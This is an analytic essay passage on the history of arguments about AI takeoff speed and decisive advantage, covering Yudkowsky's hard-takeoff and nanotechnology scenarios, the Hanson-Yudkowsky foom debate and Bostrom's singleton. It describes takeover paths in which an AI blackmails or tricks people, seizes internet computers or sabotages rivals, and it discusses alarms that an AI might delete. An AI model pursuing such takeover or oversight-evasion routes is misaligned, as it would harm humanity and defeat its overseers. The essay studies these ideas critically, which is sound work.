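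In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Singularity Institute's stated goal was to create a seed AI, an AI that starts with modest abilities and improves its own design until it far surpasses people.

### From one machine to absolute power

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the future he treated as the default. A single seed AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. It works out how to make molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things by placing individual atoms, and gets it by the fastest route physics allows. The first AI to do this would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

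The gap step needs almost no further argument in this story. Suppose Alder's machine goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a week, and Birch is a month behind. Alder's takeoff then ends more than three weeks before Birch's begins. Yudkowsky called a takeoff of weeks or hours a "hard takeoff", and thought it would start once a machine had enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code. He expected that if the programming took decades, faster computers would let the takeoff start from a less intelligent machine and make it go faster.

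He called the resulting power unavoidable, "a direct consequence of the maximum potential speed of self-improvement", but a machine that thinks a million times faster than people still needs some way to turn its thinking into control over matter. He expected nanotechnology to provide this, so his conclusion about power depends on a claim about chemistry and laboratories that could be false even if everything he said about self-improvement were true.

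### Caution and prediction

One way Yudkowsky used the idea of a fast takeoff was as an engineer's safety margin. He wrote that someone estimating a toll bridge's revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but someone designing the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A designer of "Friendly" AI, his name for AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, should likewise plan for the hardest case, in which takeoff lasts weeks or hours, the machine has its own nanotechnology, and a fatal mistake in the first version cannot be corrected. He added that a 0.1 percent chance of such a machine, if it puts billions of lives at stake, deserves about as much weight as the certainty of an AI that controls city traffic.

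This is a good argument for designing with a fast takeoff in mind, but not for expecting one. Yudkowsky recognized the difference, and said he pictured an extremely powerful AI and a very rapid takeoff both because it was the cautious assumption and because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario".

The two uses assume different numbers of machines. His cautious designer assumes that there will be many AIs with different goals and that any one of them could do severe damage. He listed a single AI among the assumptions too comfortable to rely on, yet he predicted exactly that. Engineering caution therefore doesn't support the argument that one machine will gain a decisive strategic advantage. That argument depends on his prediction, which he supported with the general dynamics of self-improvement, without estimating how quickly improvements get harder to find.

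### An alarm for 3 a.m.

Yudkowsky's proposed alarm suggests how fast he thought an AI might improve itself. His example was a program like Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote to discover and revise its own rules of thumb. If such a program normally made 1,000 improvements to itself a day, he wanted a counter to page the programmers and shut it down when it made 50,000, or fifty days' worth, within 24 hours.

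He wanted the counter to check after every improvement rather than once an hour, because a machine using the full potential of the computer chips of 2001 "could conceivably go a very, very long way in an hour". For a more mature AI, he preferred stages. At 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the AI would choose to stop improving itself. At 51,000 it would choose to shut down, and at 51,050 a separate piece of code would shut it down whatever it chose.

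He recognized that the alarm, which counts improvements, would not go off if the AI made only a few very large ones, or if it reached general intelligence within its first 50,000. The AI might also delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. He expected almost every alarm to be false, but recommended the device anyway because it took little effort to build.

Yudkowsky even thought that Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk by switching on Eurisko, which was in fact nowhere near a takeoff. Before the first atomic test, physicists had calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It disturbed Yudkowsky that, as far as he knew, nobody had done anything similar for Eurisko.

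Yudkowsky also considered what a project should do if a hard takeoff began while the public was still unprepared. He would want the project to call the institute's adviser on Friendliness, a post the institute hoped to fund. Because he feared a global panic, he would want the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky himself. Only a handful of people would then know that the future was being settled.

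### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky thought that a world under one supreme authority, which Cade had feared, could be the best outcome available with the right machine. He called this machine the Transition Guide, a Friendly AI that he hoped would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through to whatever came next. He saw no good reason why it "should not race at maximum speed" to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get.

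People who object to this, he argued, confuse having absolute physical power with ruling as a dictator. Humans abuse power because evolution gave them a tendency to do so, and a designed mind need not have it. He made his verdict strictly conditional on this point. But an AI without that tendency could still be dangerous. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a paper for the institute, argued that a machine might take everything without any appetite for power, because energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, and humans need them to survive. The AI's safety therefore depends on getting its goals right.

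The Transition Guide might then build, or turn itself into, what Yudkowsky called a Sysop, short for "system operator". A Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Harming someone without their consent would become impossible, like breaking a law of physics. In his sketch, the Sysop's tiny machines sweep the Earth, and everyone alive can either move into a computer with a six-billionth share of the solar system or stay behind. A Sysop would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though one that interferes as little as possible.

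He defended the idea by comparing new superintelligences to cards drawn from a deck. If each one gets its own territory, most may be good, but sooner or later one will be the ace of spades, an aggressor that takes whatever the others cannot defend. If each has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is 63 percent among 100 of them and over 99 percent among 500. Perfect defences would not solve the problem, because a cruel ruler could then torture the inhabitants of his own territory and nobody could get in to stop him.

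With a Sysop, the world runs the risk of creating a bad superintelligence only once, which is much safer than running it repeatedly if the first one is very likely to be good. But if the first is as likely to be bad as good, the world has an even chance of losing everything. The case for a Sysop therefore depends on its builders being very likely to get its goals right at the first attempt, and Yudkowsky was more hopeful about this in 2001 than he was a few years later. He said that the AI would work out whether a Sysop was a good idea, so the programmers would not decide whether to have one, but this didn't give anyone else the choice either.

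### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a calmer and more widely read version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. He defined a first-mover effect as a situation in which the outcome for all intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some key threshold. The effect requires that the first AI across the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and can stop a later hostile AI from doing so if it is Friendly.

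His first candidate for the threshold was the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. His analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly adding layers of uranium and graphite. Nothing dramatic happened until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. Yudkowsky asked readers to compare an AI in which each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, which may not take long on a fast computer, the first process has practically died out, while the second is producing about 400 improvements for each one it began with.

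The analogy shows how a smooth build-up can end in a jump, but it is less helpful about how big the jump would be. As AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out, older explosives also worked by chain reaction. Nuclear weapons were such a leap because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The easiest improvements also come first, as Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010, so a program's multiplier could start at 1.0006 and fall below one as they run out.

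A first mover does not necessarily need a long lead. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, one AI cracks protein folding three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before it. If the leader can use those six hours to disable the rival's research, it wins. In a third, the first AI to take over the internet's computing power keeps it out of the hands of the others and then slows their projects by economic pressure, manipulation or blackmail. He compared all this with the human species, which was only slightly ahead of its cousins and "still wound up with all the technological marbles". (The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first-mover claim in a long exchange with him, from June to December 2008 by the dates in Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.)

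The first-mover effect shaped Yudkowsky's ideas about what to do. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group refuses, which might be true of a worldwide ban on a technology. A majoritarian strategy, such as passing a law, needs most people to cooperate and often takes decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place, and he thought raising $100 million was vastly easier than changing politics across the world.

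Yudkowsky argued that if the first mover determines the outcome, one project that builds a Friendly AI before anybody builds a careless one is enough, though it has to succeed on the first try. If a single bad AI could do global damage that no good AI could prevent, only a strategy that everyone followed would work, and he thought humanity would then be doomed. He regarded which of these situations we are in as a fact about nature that nobody gets to choose, like the speed of light.

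The claim that the first self-improving AI would win became a reason for a small group to try to build it first. The reasoning is sound if the premises are, but someone who is wrong about the first-mover effect might pass up slower cooperative approaches that would have worked. Yudkowsky thought this was the smaller mistake, because a project prepared for a first mover could switch to helping other projects if no sharp jump came, while plans made for slow growth would fail badly if one did. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later discussion among alignment researchers, one participant suggested that the alternative was to delay AI and invest in raising human intelligence by cloning or embryo selection. Yudkowsky had rejected that option, fearing that biology would be too slow.

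### Nanotechnology by mail order

Yudkowsky argued that a very clever program could overpower anyone because intelligence can produce weapons. He thought that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no remarkable claws or teeth, and beat lions and wolves by inventing weapons. This is a strong reply to anyone who pictures intelligence as skill at chess. It gives less support to the idea that a program could gain power quickly, since early humans were clever for tens of thousands of years before they had guns.

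His answer on speed was to ask what a whole civilisation would do if it could touch the outside world only through arms that moved at a crawl. It would put all its ingenuity into building faster arms. He estimated that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours, the same speed-up as in Vinge's story of the locked house, and he described one path such a mind might take:

- It solves protein folding well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs in a complicated chemical process.
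- It emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which already promised delivery within 72 hours.
- It pays, tricks or blackmails someone into mixing the contents of the vials.
- The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions and build a better machine, and so on up to full nanotechnology.

He imagined all this might take about a week, which the fast mind would experience as more than 19,000 years. After that the AI could rearrange the solar system unopposed, without needing robot armies or economic pressure.

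Alder's missile defence had to wait for factories. The story avoids this difficulty with machinery that copies itself, which needs no factories beyond the first machine. Growing from a billionth of a gram to a million tonnes takes about 70 doublings, or three days at one doubling an hour and ten weeks at one a day. If copying works at all, and there is enough energy and raw material, the outcome depends on building the first working copier, not on manufacturing capacity.

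That requires the chemistry to be possible. Yudkowsky relied on the engineer Eric Drexler's calculations for molecular arms that would perform more than a million operations a second. Nobody has built such arms. Living cells show that molecular machines can exist and copy themselves, but it is disputed whether a designer could far outdo them. Yudkowsky has suggested that evolution had little reason to make bone stronger, since muscle tears first. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, answers that stronger bone would still help an animal, because it could carry less of it. If so, the fact that bone is no stronger suggests that nature may already be closer to the limits than he assumed.

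The story also depends on the AI needing very few experiments. A week leaves room for perhaps two deliveries at 72 hours each, so almost everything has to work the first time. If the design takes 100 rounds of testing, one after another, it takes 300 days however fast the designer thinks. A rival one month behind then has plenty of time to reach superintelligence too, so the lead is not decisive. Running many tests at once would help, but large orders cost money and attract attention, and the later rounds depend on the earlier results. Supporters of the story have to believe that thought can replace nearly all of this work. It can where known physics predicts the result accurately, but for crowded mixtures of thousands of interacting molecules, people have mostly had to run the experiments.

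There is some evidence on the first item in his list. *Gamers, citizen science, and protein structures (Video link)*, an article from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, notes that protein design had a key role in proposals for molecular manufacturing from the beginning, and that designing proteins and predicting their shapes are both very hard. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to crack protein folding "suffices" for nanotechnology, within the time it takes laboratories to turn orders around. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most single proteins with great accuracy, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins, but nanotechnology of the kind he described has not followed. His 2001 claim was wrong if he meant predicting shapes. His later version requires much more, proteins that work together to a plan, and AlphaFold does not settle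 whether a superintelligence could manage that.

Yudkowsky said that the story was only something he had thought of, that every added detail made it less probable, and that a smarter mind would find a better way. If one route were blocked, it would take another. This is reasonable because an attacker needs only one route to work, but the routes are not independent. Slow experiments and machinery that takes years to build would obstruct most of them at once, including those nobody has thought of. A route that needs no new technology, such as persuading people or breaking into existing weapons systems, would avoid this problem, but the AI would then have to overcome armed states using existing tools. A Lawfare reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, wrote that the book did not conclusively settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing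 humanity.

### Dates and second thoughts

In its early years the Singularity Institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It built no such AI, and by 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the institute did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would come, and that nobody could be very confident of human-level AI within the next few decades.

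By then Yudkowsky had also given up his early plan. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes the moment he realized he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", because he did not know how to build a Friendly AI. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with his name. But he mainly gave up his confidence that he could make the first machine safe. The 2006 chapter still includes the sharp jump, the nanotechnology and the first mover.

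This left Yudkowsky in an awkward position, as the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, pointed out in the comments on the 2008 post. Legg observed that the institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. It was therefore unlikely to be first, and if the first machine decides the future, its work was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that other developers were always telling him that someone else would get there first if he delayed. He thought you had to put rivals and time pressure out of your mind to see what the problem required. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that getting somewhere faster is pointless if you don't know that the outcome is good.

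Both sides have a point, because the first-mover effect makes a careless winner disastrous and a careful project that comes second nearly worthless. One response is to share safety work with whoever is ahead, and the institute hoped to employ someone to advise other projects. Another is to look for a single action by an AI that would remove the danger from all later AIs, which Yudkowsky and others eventually called a "pivotal act". A third is to stop everyone. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky now regards a binding worldwide shutdown as the only viable policy. That comes close to what he called a unanimous strategy, the kind he once considered least likely to work.

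## Local or worldwide takeoff: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson disputed the first-mover claim, but he thought growth could become very fast. Judging by earlier jumps in growth, he guessed that machine intelligence could cut the world economy's doubling time from about sixteen years to between a week and a month. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to happen inside one project. A takeoff's locality is the degree to which it stays inside one project, and the gap step depends heavily on locality. If many firms and countries speed up at the same pace, none of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, however fast they all grow.

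Most of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky appeared in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought a fast, local rise of this kind was "likely".

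### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone who doubted it should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

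Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a modern computer, because useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

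He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large when a few design choices determine quality, or when one win makes the next easier. It tends to be small when competitors share standards, copy one another, or buy inputs from one another, because suppliers share in their customers' gains. On this view, even UberTool would have to buy most of what it uses, so its suppliers would grow with it.

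Hanson used the same list to explain history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and early humans left the chimpanzees far behind. Farming and industry also greatly sped up growth, but their benefits spread much more widely. He attributed the difference to how easily information leaks. Hunters could copy farmers, whereas chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind a better brain. So anyone who expects one AI to leave the others behind, as humans left chimpanzees, has to explain what would stop the others from copying it.

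In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson applied the point about inputs to physical goods. Big plants are often cheaper to run than small ones, and he saw no general law that production becomes more local. The less local production is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs in secret. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent cover stories and start with a few proteins ordered by mail. Hanson was struck by how much this assumed, since a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except place the order would have to know how to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined.

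### Feeding the output back in

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this helped explain Engelbart's failure, since a mouse does not improve the brain that designs the next mouse. He argued that throughout history, products had accumulated while the thing that made them stayed roughly the same. Natural selection built brains that did not redesign it, and people then built science and technology with brains they could not rewrite. He concluded that an AI that rewrites its own code would be the first designer to redesign itself thoroughly.

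Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement with a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while someone who reinvests it gets compound growth. Mathematically, recursion replaces y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on how much there has been already. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could use such equations to predict a real AI, whose progress would come in jumps. But he thought a process that feeds back into itself in this way should either fizzle out or explode. Growth at a comfortable human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

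One of Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement that fizzles out was an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it rewrites itself, it runs faster but is no better at finding improvements, so a second pass finds nothing new. Lenat's Eurisko improved some of its own rules and then stalled.

Yudkowsky cited the evolution of the human brain as evidence that a mind better at designing minds could set off an intelligence explosion. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Apparently better brains did not become much harder for evolution to find on the way to the human level. But evolution searches blindly, and Yudkowsky admitted that intelligent designers might face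 diminishing returns where it did not. This seems a bigger problem for his argument than he allowed, because skilled designers make the easy improvements first. He replied that there is no reason for the easy improvements to run out at just about the human level.

Hanson thought the mathematics left too much out. In a real economy dozens of things speed one another up, yet the total has grown roughly exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model of only two of them, without diminishing returns, can produce a curve that goes to infinity. So for centuries the economy has stayed in the narrow range between leveling off and exploding that Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was unlikely to hit. Yudkowsky could answer that it did so with unchanged human brains, and the historical record can't settle what happens when the brains change too.

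In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described how slow self-improvement could become fast. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a large number, and has ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also benefits from the new hardware. The story was more plausible in 2008, when an AI project might have been small. A developer that already uses hundreds of thousands of specialised chips has much less to gain from other people's computers.

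### Can AIs trade what they know?

Yudkowsky gave his main argument for a local takeoff in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He observed that nobody building an AI could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". AIs with different designs would find it even harder to trade improvements to their code, so an AI would find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement. He argued that by the time AIs were sophisticated enough to overcome this barrier, they would also be able to do AI research, and the takeoff would already have started.

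Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle into a few. He thought the AI researchers of 2008 used incompatible designs because they were more interested in writing papers than in building working systems. He argued that commercial developers would have reason to adopt common standards, and that loners who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that shared their improvements. He had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people were writing out common-sense knowledge by hand.

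By the end of the exchange, Hanson thought the disagreement was mainly about the relative importance of architecture and content. A system's architecture is its few most important features, which are hard to swap, and its content is the many small parts that make up the rest. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content that others can also obtain, one project will not get far ahead. A local takeoff would need a long series of powerful insights into architecture, each giving the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered "nowhere near enough". Whether that is enough depends on where the project starts. Fourteen doublings would be enough for the ten-thousandfold jump that Christiano later thought a billion-dollar team would need.

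Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded improvements freely with one another, people could not join in, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Humans would be like a country that no one can invest in. Hanson answered that the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to risk those by exterminating people. This disagreement resembles the one over Moravec's robot companies. If Yudkowsky is right, humanity could lose control even if no single AI gains a decisive advantage.

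### Thousands of copies of one engineer

Hanson said the kind of machine intelligence he understood best was whole-brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. In *Emulations Go Foom* he expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. It would spend that time making its emulations cheaper and start selling them as soon as they cost less than skilled workers. Rivals would catch up as information leaked. The leader might make trillions, and its country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but it would not rule the world.

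Shulman pointed out that the leading project could use the emulations itself. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can copy its best engineers, limited only by the supply of computers. In his model, research accumulates at the rate h × e, where h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As the stock of research (s) grows, e rises too. For example, if e doubles every time s doubles, a project that doubles its research once a year would double it about every five weeks with ten times the hardware.

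Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". The true cost of using something yourself is the money you could have made by renting it out. Suppose Alder can run an emulated engineer for $20,000 a year and rent it to Birch for $150,000. Every copy Alder keeps costs it $150,000 in lost rent, which is what Birch would pay, so Alder's research is no cheaper than Birch's. This is right if many companies are selling emulations. But Alder is the only seller, and if it put a million more copies on the market, the rent would collapse. The extra copies it keeps therefore cost it much less than $150,000 each. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he said the leader would get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail". How much the advantage matters depends on how long Alder stays the only seller, and therefore on leaks.

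Shulman also suggested how so many workers could stick together. They could all be copies of a few carefully chosen people who shared the project's aims, and the project could keep restoring them from saved versions before their values drifted. He thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, and that a government could use such a workforce to set up a singleton. Hanson objected that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions, and said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He thought people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war help bring one about.

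In Hanson's scenario, emulations live close to subsistence, and owners routinely shut down those whose skills have gone out of date. Shulman argued that whole groups of copies would have to accept this without revolting, and that if owners could control them that well, a government could also control them well enough to take over the world. Hanson replied that ordinary precautions would be enough, such as hardware that can be switched off remotely and a preference for workers with no history of revolt, and that these don't lead to a totalitarian world. Shulman asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use such methods to set up a singleton, but Hanson did not give a probability.

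### The multiplication factor k

Five years later, in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) said that the central unknown was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He kept his comparison with the nuclear pile and used k, the physicists' symbol for the pile's multiplier. For an AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

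Suppose each improvement leads to k more. Those lead to k², and so on, so the total gain is S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. If k is below 1, this total has a limit. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so S − kS = 1, and S = 1/(1 − k). The total is twice the original gain if k is 0.5, ten times if k is 0.9, and a hundred times if k is 0.99. At k = 1, every round adds as much as the first, and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is bigger than the one before.

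This makes the difference between fizzling out and exploding less stark. A project with k = 0.9 never takes off by itself, but it still gets ten times as much out of every idea as a project that cannot reinvest. That could give it a very valuable lead over competitors, though probably not a decisive one.

The report described three possible worlds:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Good ideas become so much harder to find that a million copies of a genius achieve only a little more than one, and life continues much as before.
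- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth everywhere, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick. One system improves itself so fast that it soon leaves everyone else behind.

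The time between rounds also matters. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the reaction took as long as two minutes to double only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, even with k above 1, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories might double its abilities only every few years, while one that can rewrite its software or get hold of existing computers doesn't have that delay.

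Hanson's question can also be framed in terms of k, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. Suppose that k is 1.1 for the world as a whole. If improvements stay where they were made, k is also 1.1 inside the leading project, and the project can take off alone. If half of the follow-up improvements happen in other organisations, k inside the project is only 0.55, so the project gets about 2.2 times the original gain and stops, while the world as a whole still takes off. Someone could therefore accept Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement and still agree with Hanson that takeoff would not be local. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the value of k, and presented the problem as an open one.

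### Two later rounds

Hanson restated his objection in July 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, in a post called *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He thought Bostrom had explored the consequences of one project racing ahead without giving much reason to expect it. He argued that the world economy already improves itself, using the abilities of everyone in it. To race ahead, a project that starts as a tiny part of that economy would have to become better at improving itself than the rest of the world is at improving things.

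In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Its predecessor had studied human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. The program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. In Hanson's terms, a simple architecture had beaten a great deal of content. One laboratory had done this without relying on many specialist suppliers. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program rewriting itself.

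Hanson replied that people had long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. These tools had not produced general intelligence, because most problems need complicated combinations of tools. He expected AlphaGo Zero to be one more useful tool, far from the last one needed. Go is also unusually convenient for machine learning, because a computer can simulate and score any game perfectly and so make its own data, which it can't do for running a company or curing a disease.

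The result is weaker evidence about how far one project can get ahead of its rivals than about architecture. In May 2018 Facebook released an open-source program that was based on the same approach and had won all 14 of its games against leading professionals. DeepMind's lead over at least one rival had therefore lasted about seven months. But DeepMind had published its method, which a project trying to take over the world would not do.

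### What language models have settled

Language models are a better test because they are the closest thing so far to the general AI both men had in mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better". Readers disagreed about many of its judgments on individual predictions.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all the leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers build on models that others have released, and train weaker models on the answers of stronger ones. The 2023 review added that people can combine two image-making models with a common origin by averaging their internal numbers. Some readers replied that this works only for models that share their early training, and that companies mostly train each large model from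 scratch. This does make sharing harder than copying a file, but followers can keep up without merging their models with the leader's if they can copy its methods and learn from its outputs.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right about data. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But he expected that people would have to organise that knowledge, as they did for Cyc, and he called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models came much closer to the approach he dismissed than to Cyc. It is also less clear than it was in 2023 that human writing limits them, because AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had managed to prove.

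Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would be built. In 2008 he said he would "emphatically not" use neural networks. He also said people were fooling themselves if they planned to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it, which is roughly what worked. He suspected at the time that a program about as capable as a person could run on an ordinary desktop computer, but leading developers spend billions of dollars on computing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalled the older picture as a "brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with very little computing power. He still thinks this could happen with a different kind of AI that works more like the brain, and the existence of language models doesn't rule it out.

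The large budgets don't support Hanson on every point, though, because his scenario mostly has dozens of groups in the race, but only a few companies can afford to be near the front.

Hanson's order of events also looks wrong. He expected emulated brains to come before other kinds of human-level AI, but as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky did well on generality. He predicted that no system would reach human-like performance at something like biology research if it could do only that, just as no economy could make only toasters. A single language model now writes programs, translates and answers medical questions, unlike the many narrow specialists he took Hanson to expect.

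Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to the human level without the AI doing much to improve itself, and said that this would count against him "to some degree". Progress on language models has looked a good deal like that so far. His other prediction, which is still open, was that such an AI was even less likely to keep improving smoothly past the level of a very clever person without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

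AI systems now do a growing part of the research that improves them, and each company can use its best models to develop its next ones, as Shulman expected emulation projects to do. If the improvements mostly stay inside the company that finds them, the gap in ability between the leader and its nearest rival should widen as AI takes over more of the work. If they leak as quickly as Hanson thought, followers should stay close behind even when progress becomes very fast.

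## How Bostrom defined the terms and argued the case, 2002 to 2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether one project could leave all the others behind, but they never settled on a name for the winner's position. Both terms now in use come from Nick Bostrom. He used "singleton" in print twelve years before he defined "decisive strategic advantage", and he first presented a singleton as a way to prevent some existential risks.

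### A cure for competition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. In an appendix he described a danger much like Moravec's robot economy. Minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people. Those that spent some of their resources on "hobbies", which bring in no income, would lose ground to those that didn't. The hobbyists would merely own a shrinking share of total wealth if property rights were nearly perfect, but otherwise they might die out, and much of what people value could disappear with them.

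A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only solution might be a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He called this a singleton, and gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples.

He also described takeovers by a single winner in the same paper, but he did not connect them with the word. In one, a person's mind is copied onto a computer and improves itself in a runaway process while everyone else stays at roughly human level. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a repressive world government. He said these outcomes depended on the superintelligence arising suddenly and being powerful enough to take over. He also wrote that a badly programmed superintelligence could wipe out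 humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He ranked that risk below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology.

In 2005 Bostrom expanded his remarks into a short paper, *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal the following year. His examples of a singleton included a world republic, a dictatorship, and a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same basic values. A machine that enforced a few background rules without people noticing it from day to day would also qualify. All of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

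Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, steer evolution away from the fate of the hobbyists, and stop a scramble to colonise space from using up the resources it was meant to secure. It could also prevent a state, an elite group or an individual from obtaining a "decisive technological advantage", such as superintelligence, and using it to harm everyone else. The remedy was for everybody to set up a singleton on fairer terms before anyone gained such an advantage. Later in the paper, he wrote that a singleton might come about if an agency with a "decisive lead" in AI or nanotechnology used its technology to stop others from catching up. These two phrases are the closest forerunners of the 2014 term, but he did not say how large the lead would have to be.

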